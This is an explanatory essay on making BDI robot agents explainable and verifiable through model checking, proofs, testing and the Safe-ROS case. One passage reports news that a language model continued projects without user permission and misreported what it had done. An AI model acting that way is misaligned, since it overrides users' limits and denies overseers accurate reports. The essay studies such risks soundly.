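In AIhub's *Think like a human* (2023), Daniele Meli summarises a survey of logic programming for robots and claims that both the input language and the resulting strategy are close to natural language, which makes the robot easier for people to supervise. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, call the rule-based systems of the 1980s a "glass box" because their developers could trace the reasoning step by step. Both claims are plausible for small programs, but neither source reports a measurement. A useful experiment would be to give people a few hundred plans, one of which contradicts what the customer asked for, and count how many people find the contradiction.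 User studies of BDI agents mostly test how people react to explanations of single decisions instead.

The delivery robot example gives some reason to expect a poor result. Even with only three plans, P2 has a hidden dependence on the order of selection. The number of pairs of plans that could interact in this way grows from three in that example to 44,850 in a program with 300 plans.

One answer is to give people something shorter to read. Merhout and Inclezan (2026), in *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, keep the rules of conduct apart from the rest of the program and write them in AOPL, a language for permissions and obligations that Gelfond and Lobo designed. The word "normally" marks a rule that allows exceptions, and "prefer" ranks two such rules. With these, the home could write down the exception that Mr Moreau's three o'clock tablet needs:

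```
d1(R): normally ¬permitted(enter(R)) if asleep(R)
d2(R): normally permitted(enter(R)) if urgent_medicine(R)
prefer(d2(R), d1(R))
```

A head nurse could probably follow this after five minutes' instruction. Each policy becomes several rules in Answer Set Programming, a relative of Prolog in which a solver searches for sets of statements that satisfy all the rules. The nurse never needs to see these rules, but she would need to know that in the system Merhout and Inclezan describe, breaking a policy adds a penalty to a plan instead of ruling it out. The solver looks for the plan with the smallest total penalty, so the agent will break even a strict policy if every alternative has a higher total. A policy of this kind is therefore not yet a safety property, although the word "permitted" makes it look like one.

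Luckcuck and colleagues suggest a different shortcut, translating the verified properties into natural language so that people without formal training can check them against the requirements. The head nurse would then read R1 to R3 and leave the plans to the verifier. This seems the better reply, but it gives up much of the argument that logic-based languages are needed for readability. If the proof connects the requirements to the program, only the requirements have to be readable, and one can write readable requirements for a program in any language.

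Another limit of reading is that it reveals only what somebody wrote. Bădică and colleagues describe rule-based systems as brittle, because a question outside the rules produces a failure or an "I don't know". Extending the rules is slow manual work, a problem known as the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. "I don't know" is acceptable from a system that answers questions, but a robot may be in the middle of a task when something happens that its rules don't cover. Suppose the fire alarm goes off while the delivery robot is taking soup to Mrs Weber, and the building system reports the alarm to it. No plan has the alarm as its trigger, so the interpreter drops the event and the robot carries on towards the fire door. Explicit plans help a little, because a developer can list the events the sensors are able to report, compare them with the triggers and find the ones that no plan covers. She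 could also add a default plan that stops the robot and calls a nurse, but neither measure helps with an event that no sensor reports.

### "Why did you not deliver to room 14?"

Costantini's reason for expecting explanations from logic-based agents is that a logical proof is easy to put into words. The delivery robot is simple enough to test this by hand. Suppose Mr Moreau lives in room 14, a nurse asked for his lunch at ten past twelve, and at one o'clock she wants to know why he has not had it. The robot's reasoning at the time looked like this:

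```
event    +!deliver(lunch, moreau)

P1       trigger matches, with Item = lunch and R = moreau
         not asleep(moreau)      false: asleep(moreau) is a belief
         so P1 is not applicable

P2       trigger matches, and the context is always true
         so P2 is applicable, and the robot adopts it

P3       trigger does not match

action   report_deferral(lunch, moreau)
```

Only P1 contains the step `hand_over`, so explaining why P1 was not applicable also explains why there was no lunch. In English, the explanation might read: "I did not take lunch to room 14 because the bed sensor had reported that Mr Moreau was asleep, and I start a delivery only if I have no such report. I sent a deferral notice instead."

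This answer is good and comes from the same beliefs and plans that produced the decision, but several parts of it do not come from the derivation. The program contains no room numbers, so somebody has to supply a table that links room 14 to Mr Moreau. The program also does not store where a belief came from, so somebody has to record that this one came from the bed sensor. Otherwise the robot would tell the nurse that Mr Moreau was asleep, which is false if the sensor was stuck. The belief may be gone by one o'clock, so the robot also needs a log. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2020) describes the usual arrangement, in which a log preserves the agent's earlier mental states and actions, and an algorithm later picks out the beliefs and goals for the answer.

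The derivation can also mislead by being incomplete. An interpreter that tests conditions from left to right stops testing P1 as soon as `not asleep(moreau)` fails, so it does not check the battery. If the charge was at 20 per cent, the explanation above would still be true but would omit the second reason for deferral. The nurse might then wake Mr Moreau, repeat the request and receive another deferral notice, this time because of the battery. To avoid this, the software that writes explanations has to test the conditions the robot skipped.

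This illustrates Costantini's caveat that transparency is not guaranteed by default and comes from careful design. Luckcuck and colleagues propose one such design, though they do not report an implementation. In their architecture, the BDI agent and a separate component called the Explainer both receive all of the system's information, from raw sensor data to the reasons for choosing a plan. Their example is a wheeled rover that patrols a store of nuclear waste. If an operator asks why it went to one waypoint instead of another, the Explainer can look up the obstacle the sensors reported and the rule against collisions. If an inspector asks why it can't go to a waypoint next to a storage drum, there is no past decision to look up, so the Explainer makes the agent evaluate the instruction without carrying it out and reports which condition blocked it. Such a dry run would also have found the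 robot's low battery, but Luckcuck and colleagues expect that most agents would need modifications before they could do one.

### Contrasts and forced alternatives

People who ask "why" usually have an alternative in mind, and an explanation can be much shorter if it addresses only that. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, gives a procedure for it. He represents the agent's options as a tree in which goals branch into plans and plans into steps. To explain an action, the procedure collects the goals it served, the conditions that held or failed, and the available options that the agent valued less. One of his examples is an agent that fetches its own staff card to get coffee from the kitchen. The full answer to "why did you get your own card?" has six parts:

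- it wanted kitchen coffee
- it had its own card
- a staff card was available
- Ann, who has a coffee machine, was not in her office
- it preferred its own card to a colleague's
- it preferred kitchen coffee to coffee from the shop

A contrastive explanation answers a question such as "why your own card instead of a colleague's?" It leaves out everything above the point in the tree where those two options branch. The explanation then has two parts, that the agent had its own card and that it preferred to use it. Winikoff ran the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated trees. When the full explanation had more than about ten parts, the typical contrastive explanation stayed roughly the same size however long the full one became.

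For the nurse's question, the alternative to the deferral notice is P1. P1's context has two conditions, that Mr Moreau is not believed to be asleep and that the charge exceeds 25 per cent. The procedure returns the negation of the whole context, which means only that the two conditions did not both hold. This is correct but does not help the nurse, so a further step has to find out which condition was false.

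Merhout and Inclezan produce their contrasts by forcing the alternative. Their agent schedules shifts for hospital nurses under twenty policies, most of them about the nurses' preferences. When someone asks why Howard did not get the day shift on 8 February, the program adds the constraint that he must get it, solves the problem again and lists the policies that the new schedule breaks. In this case Yanni would lose the day shift she prefers. Applied to room 14, the method would force the robot to deliver and then report a violation of R2. That violation would show why the home wants the condition that a programmer typed into P1, whereas the derivation shows only the condition itself.

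Howard's case also shows how a logic program can produce an explanation that its search does not support. The solver could not finish its search, so the program stopped it after five seconds and used the latest schedule found. The output still includes the claim that if Howard had the day shift, "all possible schedules would violate policies", although the unfinished search had not established this. A note at the end adds only that other schedules might violate different policies. The error comes from the English template around the logic. A programmer wrote the sentences in these explanations in advance and attached them to the rules, so someone has to check each sentence as well.

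### Whether explanations help

Merhout and Inclezan showed their two example explanations to 12 people. Nine understood each one at first reading, but five wanted more information about Howard's. The study was small and didn't compare these explanations with any other kind, so it shows little more than that the sentences are understandable.

Winikoff's study is larger and has a comparison group. He described a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone to participants recruited online, and kept 104 responses after removing careless and inconsistent ones. Each participant saw three situations per system, with a full explanation, a contrastive one or none. People who saw contrastive explanations trusted the systems more than people who saw full ones. On a scale of 1 to 5, their median scores were 3.5 against 3.0 for the robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone. But neither group trusted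 the systems significantly more than people who got no explanation. In two of the six situations, participants with a full explanation were less confident that the system had acted correctly than participants with none. Winikoff suspects that the explanations were too long or too complex.

This weakens the case for using explanations to make users feel better about robots. It matters less for Costantini's argument, because greater trust is not necessarily better placed. Costantini wants explanations mainly so that people can find the fault after an accident, fix it and establish who is accountable. Winikoff treats both systems as trustworthy, so his results cannot show whether an explanation helps people notice a mistake. The closest evidence he cites comes from a study of autonomous vehicles by Omeiza and colleagues. Participants given contrastive explanations understood the vehicles no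 better than those given ordinary "why" explanations, but they were significantly better at assigning accountability for a collision or near miss. Luckcuck and colleagues add that several existing tools build on debugging features and may therefore suit software developers better than anyone else. Such tools might still be good enough for finding faults.

### Beliefs as data

BEL(asleep(R)) refers to a line in the belief base, so both people and the robot's own program can look it up. Before adopting a new intention, the program could also check whether an existing one already needs the wheels, and wait if so. A conventional program could store the same information, but its programmer would have to design the storage, keep it up to date and make sure that the program acts on it. In a BDI agent, the interpreter consults the belief base to choose plans, so the recorded beliefs are the ones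 that affect what the agent does.

The argument is weakest at the point where beliefs enter the logic. Beliefs come from sensors and, increasingly, from neural networks that interpret the sensors' output. Suppose the home replaces its bed sensors with cameras and a network that mistakes a sleeping resident for an awake one in 2 per cent of cases. If the nurses make 50 requests a month for residents who are asleep, the robot will set off for a sleeping person's room about once a month. As with the broken bed sensor, this would not violate R2. Meli identifies reasoning about uncertain perception as a current limitation of logic programming in robotics, mostly because combining logical deduction with probability takes so much computation.

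Luckcuck and colleagues respond by confining machine learning to narrow functions such as classifying images, and leaving the executive decisions to the BDI agent. This makes errors easy to locate, although it doesn't make the classifier more accurate. If the belief base did not contain `asleep(moreau)` when the robot set off, the plans worked as written and the fault lies in the camera or the network. If the belief was present, the fault lies in the plans or the interpreter. They also suggest showing the operator a picture of what the robot took for an obstacle, so that a person can check the classification, the one step the logic cannot check.

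### Agents driven by language models

Most new agents are instead built on large language models, which are neural networks that generate text piece by piece, predicting what is likely to come next. These agents receive instructions in ordinary language, generate a plan as text and call software tools to carry it out.

Such an agent has an exact meaning, because arithmetic determines its output from the network's weights, the input and the random numbers used for sampling. This description is as precise as any semantics of AgentSpeak. But no known part of the arithmetic corresponds to `asleep(moreau)`, so nobody can state R2 in terms of it. This suggests that explicit beliefs matter more to the case for logic than formal semantics does.

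Bădică and colleagues also compare how the two kinds of system handle a new fact. A rule-based system adds the fact to its knowledge base and uses it in later inferences. A language model can use a fact in its prompt, but the network does not change, so the fact is not available to the next user. Developers can attach an external memory that stores text between sessions, but the network still processes retrieved text as more text to continue, so the stored fact is not guaranteed to affect the next action.

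Nieves, Brännström and Guerrero (2026), in *No future for LLM-based agents without Formal Dialogue Verification*, object that these agents have no explicit beliefs, commitments or intentions that a verifier could depend on. Their proposal is to reconstruct something similar from the conversation. A verifying agent questions the language-model agent, or watches it talk to a person, and translates each assertion into a logical rule. It then combines three sets of formulas, Σ_P for the rules of the dialogue, Σ_D for what the agent has asserted and Σ_V for the properties it ought to have, and tests whether they are consistent:

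```
Σ_P ∪ Σ_D ∪ Σ_V ⊬ ⊥
```

The formula means that no contradiction follows from the three sets together. For example, a kitchen assistant might assert that everything on today's dessert list is free of nuts, and later that anything free of nuts is safe for Mrs Weber. Together, these assertions imply that everything on the list is safe for her. If Σ_V includes the requirement that being on the dessert list must never be enough to conclude that a dessert is safe for her, the check finds a contradiction and the assistant fails.

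The idea is sound but limited, because it verifies what the agent asserts and not what it does. An assistant could describe Mrs Weber's allergy correctly and then order her the walnut cake. A contradiction also doesn't show whether the agent is at fault or the specification was too strict. The approach depends on translating conversation into logic, which Nieves and colleagues list as an open problem because language model output is noisy and sensitive to context. Their paper appeared in a conference track for new ideas and contains a worked example but no experiment.

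In practice, the two kinds of agent perhaps differ most clearly in what they can do without permission. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI shelved the model's October 2026 release after internal tests in which it sometimes continued a project without asking the user and failed to disclose accurately what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* adds that the model had become better at complex tasks but worse at staying within users' limits.

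The delivery robot cannot telephone Mr Moreau's daughter, because no plan contains a step for making telephone calls. A single search of the program is enough to confirm this. The same restriction leaves the robot unable to respond when the fire alarm goes off, whereas a language model, having processed a lot of text about fire alarms, would probably suggest something sensible. Zhang and colleagues conclude that trustworthy agents need both language models, for flexibility, and formal methods, for rigour.

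### A logic program in charge of a language model

A design published in July 2026 shows what such a combination could look like. Banihashemi, Lespérance and Liaskos, in *Toward a Requirements-Driven Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Developing Trustworthy AI Agent Systems*, use the example of arranging a meeting. One could hand the whole job to a language model and let it improvise, but then nobody could say why it chose one way of contacting people over another, or rule out that it would ignore an important participant. They divide the work instead:

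1. The developers draw a goal model, a diagram that breaks "have a meeting organised" into subgoals and tasks and assigns each to a person, a logic-based agent or a language model.
2. They translate the diagram into a program in IndiGolog, a member of the Golog family that can gather information and act on it while it runs.
3. The program sends the invitations and passes each reply to a language model, which has to return three lists of times: available, preferred and possible if need be.
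4. The program stores the lists as facts, and a conventional constraint solver picks the time.

The language model turns messy input into facts that a logic program can use, much as the camera network does in the care home, but it never controls what happens next. Because the overall strategy is an IndiGolog program, its interpreter can search for a run that breaks a requirement, such as one in which the system looks for a meeting time before it has the constraints of all important participants.

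So far this is a proposal with part of the code and no measured results. The code also casts some doubt on the claim about readability, because three specialists in the field wrote it and it contains an error, though it is only about a page long. One line records that the language model has processed an email, using a predicate with four arguments. Another line, which is supposed to wait for the replies, tests a predicate of the same name with seven arguments. Prolog treats these as unrelated predicates, so the test cannot match what the other line recorded. The listing is only an illustration, and a trial run might well expose the error.

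Banihashemi and colleagues leave open whether language models interpret their input accurately enough, and whether users should check the interpretations. The checks in their design are better at detecting formatting errors than misinterpretations. If a participant writes that she is free on Thursday and the language model returns Tuesday, the solver will still use the list because its format is correct.

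The care home could adopt the same arrangement. Nurses would speak to the delivery robot in ordinary sentences, and a language model would turn each one into a goal such as `deliver(cake, weber)`. The program can check that Weber is a resident and that cake is on the menu, and then apply P1 to P3 as before. If the nurse actually said "Weller", the program cannot detect the error. If the cake contains walnuts, the program will withhold it from Mrs Weber only if somebody has entered her allergy as a belief and written a plan that checks it.

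## Proving properties of an agent before it is deployed

The delivery robot violates R2 if Mrs Weber falls asleep while it is in the corridor. Somebody had to think of that run to find the violation, and nobody will think of every run that matters in a program with 300 plans. Model checking instead automatically searches all reachable states of a system for a run that violates a property.

### Checking R2 with eight states

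To check R2, we can start with a model that leaves out most of the care home. Mrs Weber is the only resident, and the battery always has enough charge. A delivery has four stages: waiting for a request, travelling to her room, entering it and handing over the item. At each stage the robot either believes that she is asleep or doesn't, which gives eight states. ("Awake" below is short for having no belief that she is asleep.)

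Each move in the model represents one pass of the reasoning cycle, in which the interpreter updates the belief and then acts. Mrs Weber can doze off or wake up at any time, so either belief can follow any state.

| Stage before the pass | Next stage if the belief is now "awake" | Next stage if the belief is now "asleep" |
|---|---|---|
| waiting | waiting or travelling | waiting |
| travelling | travelling or entering | travelling or entering |
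| entering | handing over | handing over |
| handing over | waiting | waiting |

The belief makes a difference only in the first row, where the robot adopts P1. R2 forbids a single state, the one in which the robot is entering and believes she is asleep. The model checker begins at "waiting, awake", follows every possible move and keeps a list of the states it has seen:

1. From "waiting, awake" it reaches "waiting, asleep" and "travelling, awake".
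2. From "waiting, asleep" it reaches nothing new.
3. From "travelling, awake" it reaches "travelling, asleep", "entering, awake" and "entering, asleep", which is the forbidden state.

It then stops and prints the path that led there:

```
waiting, awake  →  travelling, awake  →  entering, asleep
```

A run like this is a counterexample, and it tells the programmer what to repair. Mrs Weber was awake when the robot chose P1 and asleep when it entered. The repair splits the journey at the door and tests the belief again there:

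```
P1: +!deliver(Item, R) : not asleep(R), charge(C), C > 25
      <- load(Item); go_to_door(R); !serve(Item, R).

P4: +!serve(Item, R) : not asleep(R)
      <- enter(R); hand_over(Item, R).

P5: +!serve(Item, R) : true
      <- report_deferral(Item, R).
```

In the model, only the second row changes. A travelling robot that now believes she is asleep either keeps travelling or, at the door, sends a deferral notice and goes back to waiting. The new search covers all seven reachable states without finding "entering, asleep". Every run of the model, however long, stays within these states, so R2 holds in every run.

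The robot has to test and enter in the same pass. If it entered one pass later, the model would need an extra stage between a successful test and entry. Mrs Weber could fall asleep during that stage, and the search would find the old fault again, though the fault would have less time to occur.

Checking R1 requires a different search because no finite run can violate it. An infinite run through a finite number of states must repeat some of them, so the checker looks for loops in which the robot never delivers or reports. It finds one in which "travelling" follows "travelling" forever, which is the run with the laundry trolley. R1 holds only if the home adds the assumption that every journey ends.

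### State explosion

The number of states grows very quickly as the model becomes more realistic. If the home has 20 residents, and the robot may or may not believe each one is asleep, there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations of beliefs. The robot can be waiting, or in one of three stages of a delivery to one of 20 people, which is 61 possibilities. The battery reading has 101 values. Multiplying these gives about 6.5 billion states. A second robot with its own battery multiplies the total by another 61 × 101, to about 40 trillion. A checker that examined a million states per second would need almost two hours for one robot and about 15 months for two.

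The usual remedy is to merge states that differ only in ways that don't affect the result. The plans and requirements compare the charge only with 25 and 10, so three bands can replace the 101 values. R2 concerns one resident at a time, so one resident can stand for all 20, which brings the model back to 24 states. But somebody has to justify each simplification. The second fails if a programmer later adds a plan that treats Mr Moreau differently from the other residents.

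Another remedy is to check a small case. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, verified a robot that searches rubble for survivors on a three-by-three grid. Their property language cannot express "every square", so they had to list all nine. The proof covers only a grid of that size, and a larger grid needs a new proof.

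### Checking the program instead of a model

Another weakness of the eight-state model, unrelated to size, is that it leaves out P3, the plan that sends the robot to recharge. In the real program, the interpreter could adopt P4 while Mrs Weber is awake and then select the intention from P3 for its next step. It would then carry out `enter(R)` in a later pass, relying on an old test. So although the model satisfies R2, the repaired program does not, unless the function that selects intentions always continues with P4 once the robot has adopted it.

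When someone rewrites an agent for a general-purpose model checker, the resulting model may not match the agent. SPIN, a widely used checker, reads models written in Promela. MCMAS, a checker for multi-agent systems, reads a file that describes the agents and their environment. Costantini points out that people usually do at least part of the rewriting by hand, which takes expertise and doesn't guarantee a match. Automatic translators reduce this risk. One translates programs in a variant of AgentSpeak(L) into Promela, but the programmer has to stay within that variant, and the translator may itself contain errors.

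Program model checking avoids the translation by exploring the runs of the actual program. Java Pathfinder does this for Java programs. It is a modified Java virtual machine (the software that executes Java programs) that records each point where execution could continue in more than one way, follows one continuation to its end, and then goes back to try the others. AJPF adapts Java Pathfinder to agents. A Gwendolen program runs in an interpreter written in Java, and this interpreter runs on Java Pathfinder. According to *Model Checking AORTA* (2015), if there are several agents, a scheduler lists those with something to do, and the checker tries each of them as the next to act.

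The bed sensors are not part of the program, so the developer has to supply a substitute. Dennis and colleagues have the substitute choose at random from all relevant perceptions whenever the agent senses its environment, and AJPF explores every choice. For the delivery robot, AJPF tries both "asleep" and "no report" each time. The developer doesn't have to know how often residents doze off, because a property that holds for every pattern of reports also holds for the real one. However, the checker may raise false alarms by finding a violation in a pattern that no real sensor produces.

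Besides the belief operator, AJPF's property language has operators for an agent's goals, intentions and actions, and for what is true in the simulated environment. An obvious way to write R2 for Mrs Weber is:

```
□¬( A(robot, enter(weber)) ∧ B(robot, asleep(weber)) )
```

This formula is subtly wrong. Dennis and colleagues define `A(robot, enter(weber))` as true if entering was the last action that changed the environment, so it stays true after the robot has entered until the robot does something else. If Mrs Weber nods off just before the robot hands her the tray, AJPF will report a violation that R2 does not contain. The programmer needs a formula, or a marker in the program, that identifies the moment of entry.

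Program model checking is also typically much slower than checking a model, according to Dennis and colleagues, and *Model Checking of vGOAL* (2024) criticises AJPF in particular for this. The paper also raises the question of whether the Java interpreters reproduce each agent language faithfully. If the home verified the robot's plans in one interpreter and ran them in another, it would reintroduce the gap that AJPF is meant to close.

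### Theorem provers and proof assistants

Theorem proving starts from a logical description of everything the agent can do and derives the property from it. This can replace the search through billions of states with a short argument. For R2, the argument is an induction over the passes of the reasoning cycle:

- At the start, the robot is not entering any room.
- Only P4 contains the step `enter(R)`, and the interpreter carries it out only in a pass in which `not asleep(R)` is true. So no pass can lead to a violation.

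R2 therefore holds after any number of passes. The argument does not depend on the number of residents or the battery reading, so it also works for a home with 2,000 beds. It does assume that nothing comes between the test and the entry, but here the assumption is explicit.

Someone has to find the proof, and Costantini notes that theorem proving is complex enough to need human help in many cases. A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof written by a person. In *Can Proof Assistants Verify Multi-Agent Systems?*, Mendez and Kampik (2025) tried a proof assistant called Lean on a small market in which a trusted mediator passes items and money between agents. They wrote the market in Soda, a language that compiles both to Scala, to run the program, and to Lean, to prove properties of it.

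Mendez and Kampik wanted to show that changing an item neither creates nor destroys any items or accounts. They set out to prove that changing an item in a list leaves the list's length the same, which is a weaker statement because a list can keep its length while one item replaces another. This still took some effort. The simplest definition of a list's length suits proofs but runs slowly, so they also had to prove that a faster definition gives the same answer. The proofs do not cover Java libraries, including the one the agents use to communicate. Mendez and Kampik claim that the translation into Scala is sound, but readers have to take this on trust.

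A follow-up paper, *Composable Verification Pipelines for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mendez and Brännström, 2026), instead uses Soda to check a finite sequence of states and actions against rules, both supplied by the user. For example, a rule that sleep inhibits entry would catch a robot entering the room of someone it already believed to be asleep. The check always terminates, which AJPF can't guarantee in practice, but it covers only the runs that users supply. Also, only a fragment of Soda translates into Lean. So far, proof assistants have contributed much less to verifying agents than model checkers have.

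### Proofs about choices and proofs about outcomes

A complete proof of R2 would still not satisfy Mr Moreau's daughter, who wants to know what happens when her father is asleep, whatever the robot believes. Fisher, Dennis and Webster argue that one can prove what an agent will choose given its beliefs, but not what will then happen in the world. Dennis and colleagues turn this into a method. In place of "nothing bad ever happens", they check that the agent always believes that nothing bad happens:

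```
□¬bad     becomes     □B(¬bad)
◇good     becomes     ◇B(good)
```

No one can exhaustively verify a robot together with its surroundings, because the real world is continuous and unpredictable. One could build a detailed model of that world, but the model's assumptions would be deep in its code, where users and even the modellers might overlook them. The agent often replaces a human pilot or operator, so it is natural to ask whether it would make the same decisions as that person, given the same information.

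The English paraphrase of the safety formula, "the agent never believes that something bad happens", contains a small error because it is weaker than the formula. An agent with no belief either way satisfies the paraphrase but not the formula. R2 resembles the paraphrase, which is why the robot with the broken bed sensor satisfies R2.

The rescue robot example shows how a proof about an agent's beliefs can support a conclusion about the world. AJPF established that if the robot never believes it sees a human, it will eventually believe it has visited every square. Dennis and colleagues then added three assumptions: the robot believes it sees a human exactly when they share a square, it is always where it believes it is, and the human stays still. From these, an automatic theorem prover derived that the robot will find the human. The proof fails without the last assumption, because a moving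 human could always be in a square the robot has just left.

The same approach works for the daughter's requirement:

```
proved about the program:     □¬( enters(R) ∧ BEL(asleep(R)) )
assumed about the sensors:    □( asleep(R) → BEL(asleep(R)) )
therefore:                    □¬( enters(R) ∧ asleep(R) )
```

The home says its bed sensors report every change within a minute, so the assumption in the middle line can be false for up to a minute each time someone falls asleep. The home can therefore prove, at most, roughly that the robot never enters the room of someone who has been asleep for more than a minute. This guarantee is weaker, but the daughter can see what it depends on, and the home can monitor the sensors while the robot is in use.

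One could object that the method assumes the difficult part, which for some requirements is nearly the whole problem. The robot heads for its dock when the charge falls to 25 per cent, so R3 holds only if the way back never uses more than 15 percentage points. Whether it does depends on the battery and the corridors, so analysing the plans cannot establish it. Engineers have other tools for physical processes that change continuously, and Dennis and colleagues regard their method as a complement to these.

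The home therefore has to examine a proof's assumptions before relying on it. The model of the environment is finite and leaves things out, such as the fire alarm. The checker and the interpreter may have bugs. The formula may not express what people want, as with R1, which allowed a robot that only sends deferral notices. The proof also no longer applies if the agent later acquires new plans.

### Safe-ROS

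Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, put a verified agent on a physical robot, a four-wheeled AgileX Scout Mini that inspects stores of nuclear waste in their scenario. The robot runs on ROS, the Robot Operating System, a widely used collection of software for connecting a robot's components. A conventional navigation system estimates the robot's position from laser scans, plans paths and drives. A separate safety system monitors for danger and can override the navigation system.

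The safety system enforces one requirement: if the robot detects an obstacle within 5 cm, it must stop immediately. It consists of a Gwendolen agent with a single plan:

```
+too_close : {True} <- stop_moving, +stopped;
```

Between the navigation system and the wheels is a third component, the interceptor. It passes on velocity commands until the agent requests a stop, and then sends commands with zero velocity instead. Benjumea and colleagues verified the agent and the interceptor separately:

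| Tool | What it examined | What it established |
|---|---|---|
| AJPF | the Gwendolen agent | Whenever the agent believes it is too close to an obstacle, it eventually believes it has stopped. |
| Dafny | a model of the interceptor, which is itself written in Python | While a stop request is in force, each incoming command leaves as zero velocity. Otherwise it leaves unchanged. |

Dafny verified three proof obligations automatically, for the interceptor's initial state, its handling of stop requests and its handling of velocity commands.

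The AJPF result is weaker than it sounds. "Immediately" has become "eventually" because AJPF cannot express deadlines, a limitation that Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge. Even a delay of a tenth of a second lets a robot travelling at half a metre per second cover 5 cm. The plan itself also adds the belief `stopped` straight after giving the command, so the property would hold even if the wheels kept turning. In addition, the simulated environment printed in the paper generates the perception `stopped` at random but never generates `too_close`, and if the agent never believes it is too close, the property holds trivially. The listing is only an excerpt, so the full code may deal with this.

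The Dafny proof is about a model, so there is again a risk that the model doesn't match the system it represents. According to the paper, the robot resumes driving once no new stop signals arrive, but in the Dafny model, a stop request stays in force until a message cancels it.

Benjumea and colleagues tested the whole system in a simulated waste store and in a laboratory. The robot had to visit three inspection points and return to its starting position. In the simulation, the safety agent intervened so often that they had to adjust the path planner, and the agent still intervened several more times after that. In the laboratory, they moved cones and barrels away from their mapped positions, sometimes while the robot was driving. The robot stopped every time it detected an obstacle within the threshold.

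The paper does not give the number of test runs or any measured stopping distances, so "every time" is hard to interpret. For example, 30 independent trials without a failure would still be compatible with a true failure rate of 9 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge that work remains. The proofs do not cover sensor errors, delayed messages or faulty motors. The two subsystems share a computer and a laser scanner, although the design calls for them to be independent. Stopping the robot in the wrong place can also be dangerous. They concede that a hardware cut-off could do the agent's present job, but they use an agent because later versions should be able to do more, such as guiding the robot back to a door.

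### How far testing gets

Most developers test their software instead of proving its properties. Winikoff and Cranefield (2014), in *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems*, calculated how many tests it would take to cover every path through a BDI program. They represent a program as a tree of goals and plans, like the one Winikoff later used for explanations.

One example program has three levels of goals, two plans for every goal, and two subgoals in every plan above the lowest level. It is small, with only 62 actions. If a goal fails as soon as its chosen plan fails, there are 128 ways for the program to succeed and 614 ways for it to fail. But BDI interpreters normally try another plan when one fails, which raises the numbers to about 6.3 trillion ways to succeed and 18 trillion ways to fail. Testing them all at a thousand tests per second would take nearly 800 years.

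A version with two levels and 14 actions shows where the numbers come from:

1. A goal at the lowest level has two plans with one action each. Without a fallback, it can succeed in two ways. With one, it can succeed in four, because either plan can work at once or after the other has failed.
2. A plan with two such subgoals can succeed in 4 × 4 = 16 ways. It can fail in 31 ways, depending on which action or subgoal goes wrong and what happened before.
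3. The top goal has two plans of this kind. Either can succeed straight away, in 2 × 16 = 32 ways, or succeed after the other has failed, in 2 × 31 × 16 = 992 ways.

The fallback raises the number of successful paths from eight to 1,024. It is largely why BDI agents are hard to test, but it also makes them much more reliable. In a larger tree, with three plans per goal, three subgoals per plan and actions that fail 5 per cent of the time, Winikoff and Cranefield calculate that the fallback reduces the chance of overall failure from 72 per cent to 0.81 per cent.

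Testers can give some paths priority over others. The two-level tree has 2,946 paths, successful and unsuccessful, but only 426 involve two or fewer failed actions, so it would make sense to begin with those.

But even covering every path would not be enough. Winikoff and Cranefield note that this criterion ignores the values of variables. In the delivery robot's original program, loading the tray, driving to the room and handing over lunch is a single path, whether or not Mrs Weber falls asleep while the robot is driving. A test in which she stays awake covers that path but does not reveal the violation of R2.

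Later work on the testability of BDI programs has turned to a weaker but far more practical criterion, which requires the tests to take every branch at least once. The 62 actions in the three-level tree can each succeed or fail, so at most 124 tests would cover every outcome, provided that each outcome can occur. But the tests would miss nearly all combinations of outcomes, and they could miss Mrs Weber's nap for the same reason as before.

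In 2014, Winikoff and Cranefield also considered formal methods for agents not ready for real-world use. Eleven years later, Safe-ROS is a proof of concept with one requirement, so there has been less progress than one might have hoped. For the care home, it is probably sensible to prove R2 for the plans, which are few, and to spend the testing time on the assumptions about how long a bed sensor takes to report that someone has fallen asleep and how much charge the robot uses on the longest way back to its dock.

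## New goals and plans that may contradict the specification

The proof of R2 covers a program with five plans. Suppose the robot acquires a sixth, either because it has worked out a quicker way to Mrs Weber's room or because another robot has sent it a plan. The proof then doesn't cover the program the robot is running.

### How an agent comes to do what nobody wrote

An agent can surprise its programmer in at least six ways, and all but one of them involve a change to the program:

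| Source | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An unforeseen combination of events | Nothing in the program | `battery_low` arrives between the test at Mrs Weber's door and the entry. |
| The agent's own conclusions | The goals | The robot adopts the goal of waking Mr Moreau. |
| Planning | The plans | A route planner finds a short cut. |
| Learning | The rules, the contexts of plans or the function that selects plans | The robot learns which corridor is usually blocked at noon. |
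| Another agent | The plans | A robot in another home passes on its delivery plans. |
| A language model | The plans | A language model writes a plan for a request that no existing plan covers. |

The run with the badly timed battery signal was possible from the start, so it is not new behaviour, and a proof that covers every run of the program also covers this one.

The goal of waking Mr Moreau could come from a rule that sounds sensible. Suppose a programmer tells the robot that whenever the same delivery fails three times, it should remove the cause. Mr Moreau's lunch delivery has failed three times because the robot believed he was asleep, so the robot now aims to make that belief false. R2 does not stop it from sounding its horn outside his door. The programmer who wrote the rule would have had trouble listing all the goals it could produce.

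Learning can change an agent's behaviour without changing any of its plans. The robot delivers lunches only because its selection function prefers P1 to P2. If it learns that deferral notices take less time than deliveries and starts to prefer P2, Mrs Weber will stop getting lunches.

Agiollo and Omicini (2025), in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, count dozens of new frameworks a year that add machine learning to BDI agents. One benefit they list is that the agents can make decisions nobody explicitly programmed. For the same reason, the old proofs about the agents' behaviour no longer apply.

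### When a change contradicts the specification

Costantini's model of a changing agent, the sequence of programs P₀, P₁, P₂ and so on, also includes a history of the events the agent has perceived and the actions it has performed. (The subscripts number whole programs, and P1 without a subscript is still the delivery plan.) Combined with the definition of conformity, this gives an exact test for a single change:

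```
The change from Pᵢ to Pᵢ₊₁ contradicts S over K if,
in some environment in K, some run that follows Pᵢ until the change
and Pᵢ₊₁ from then on violates S.
```

If Pᵢ conformed to S, the change must be responsible for the violation.

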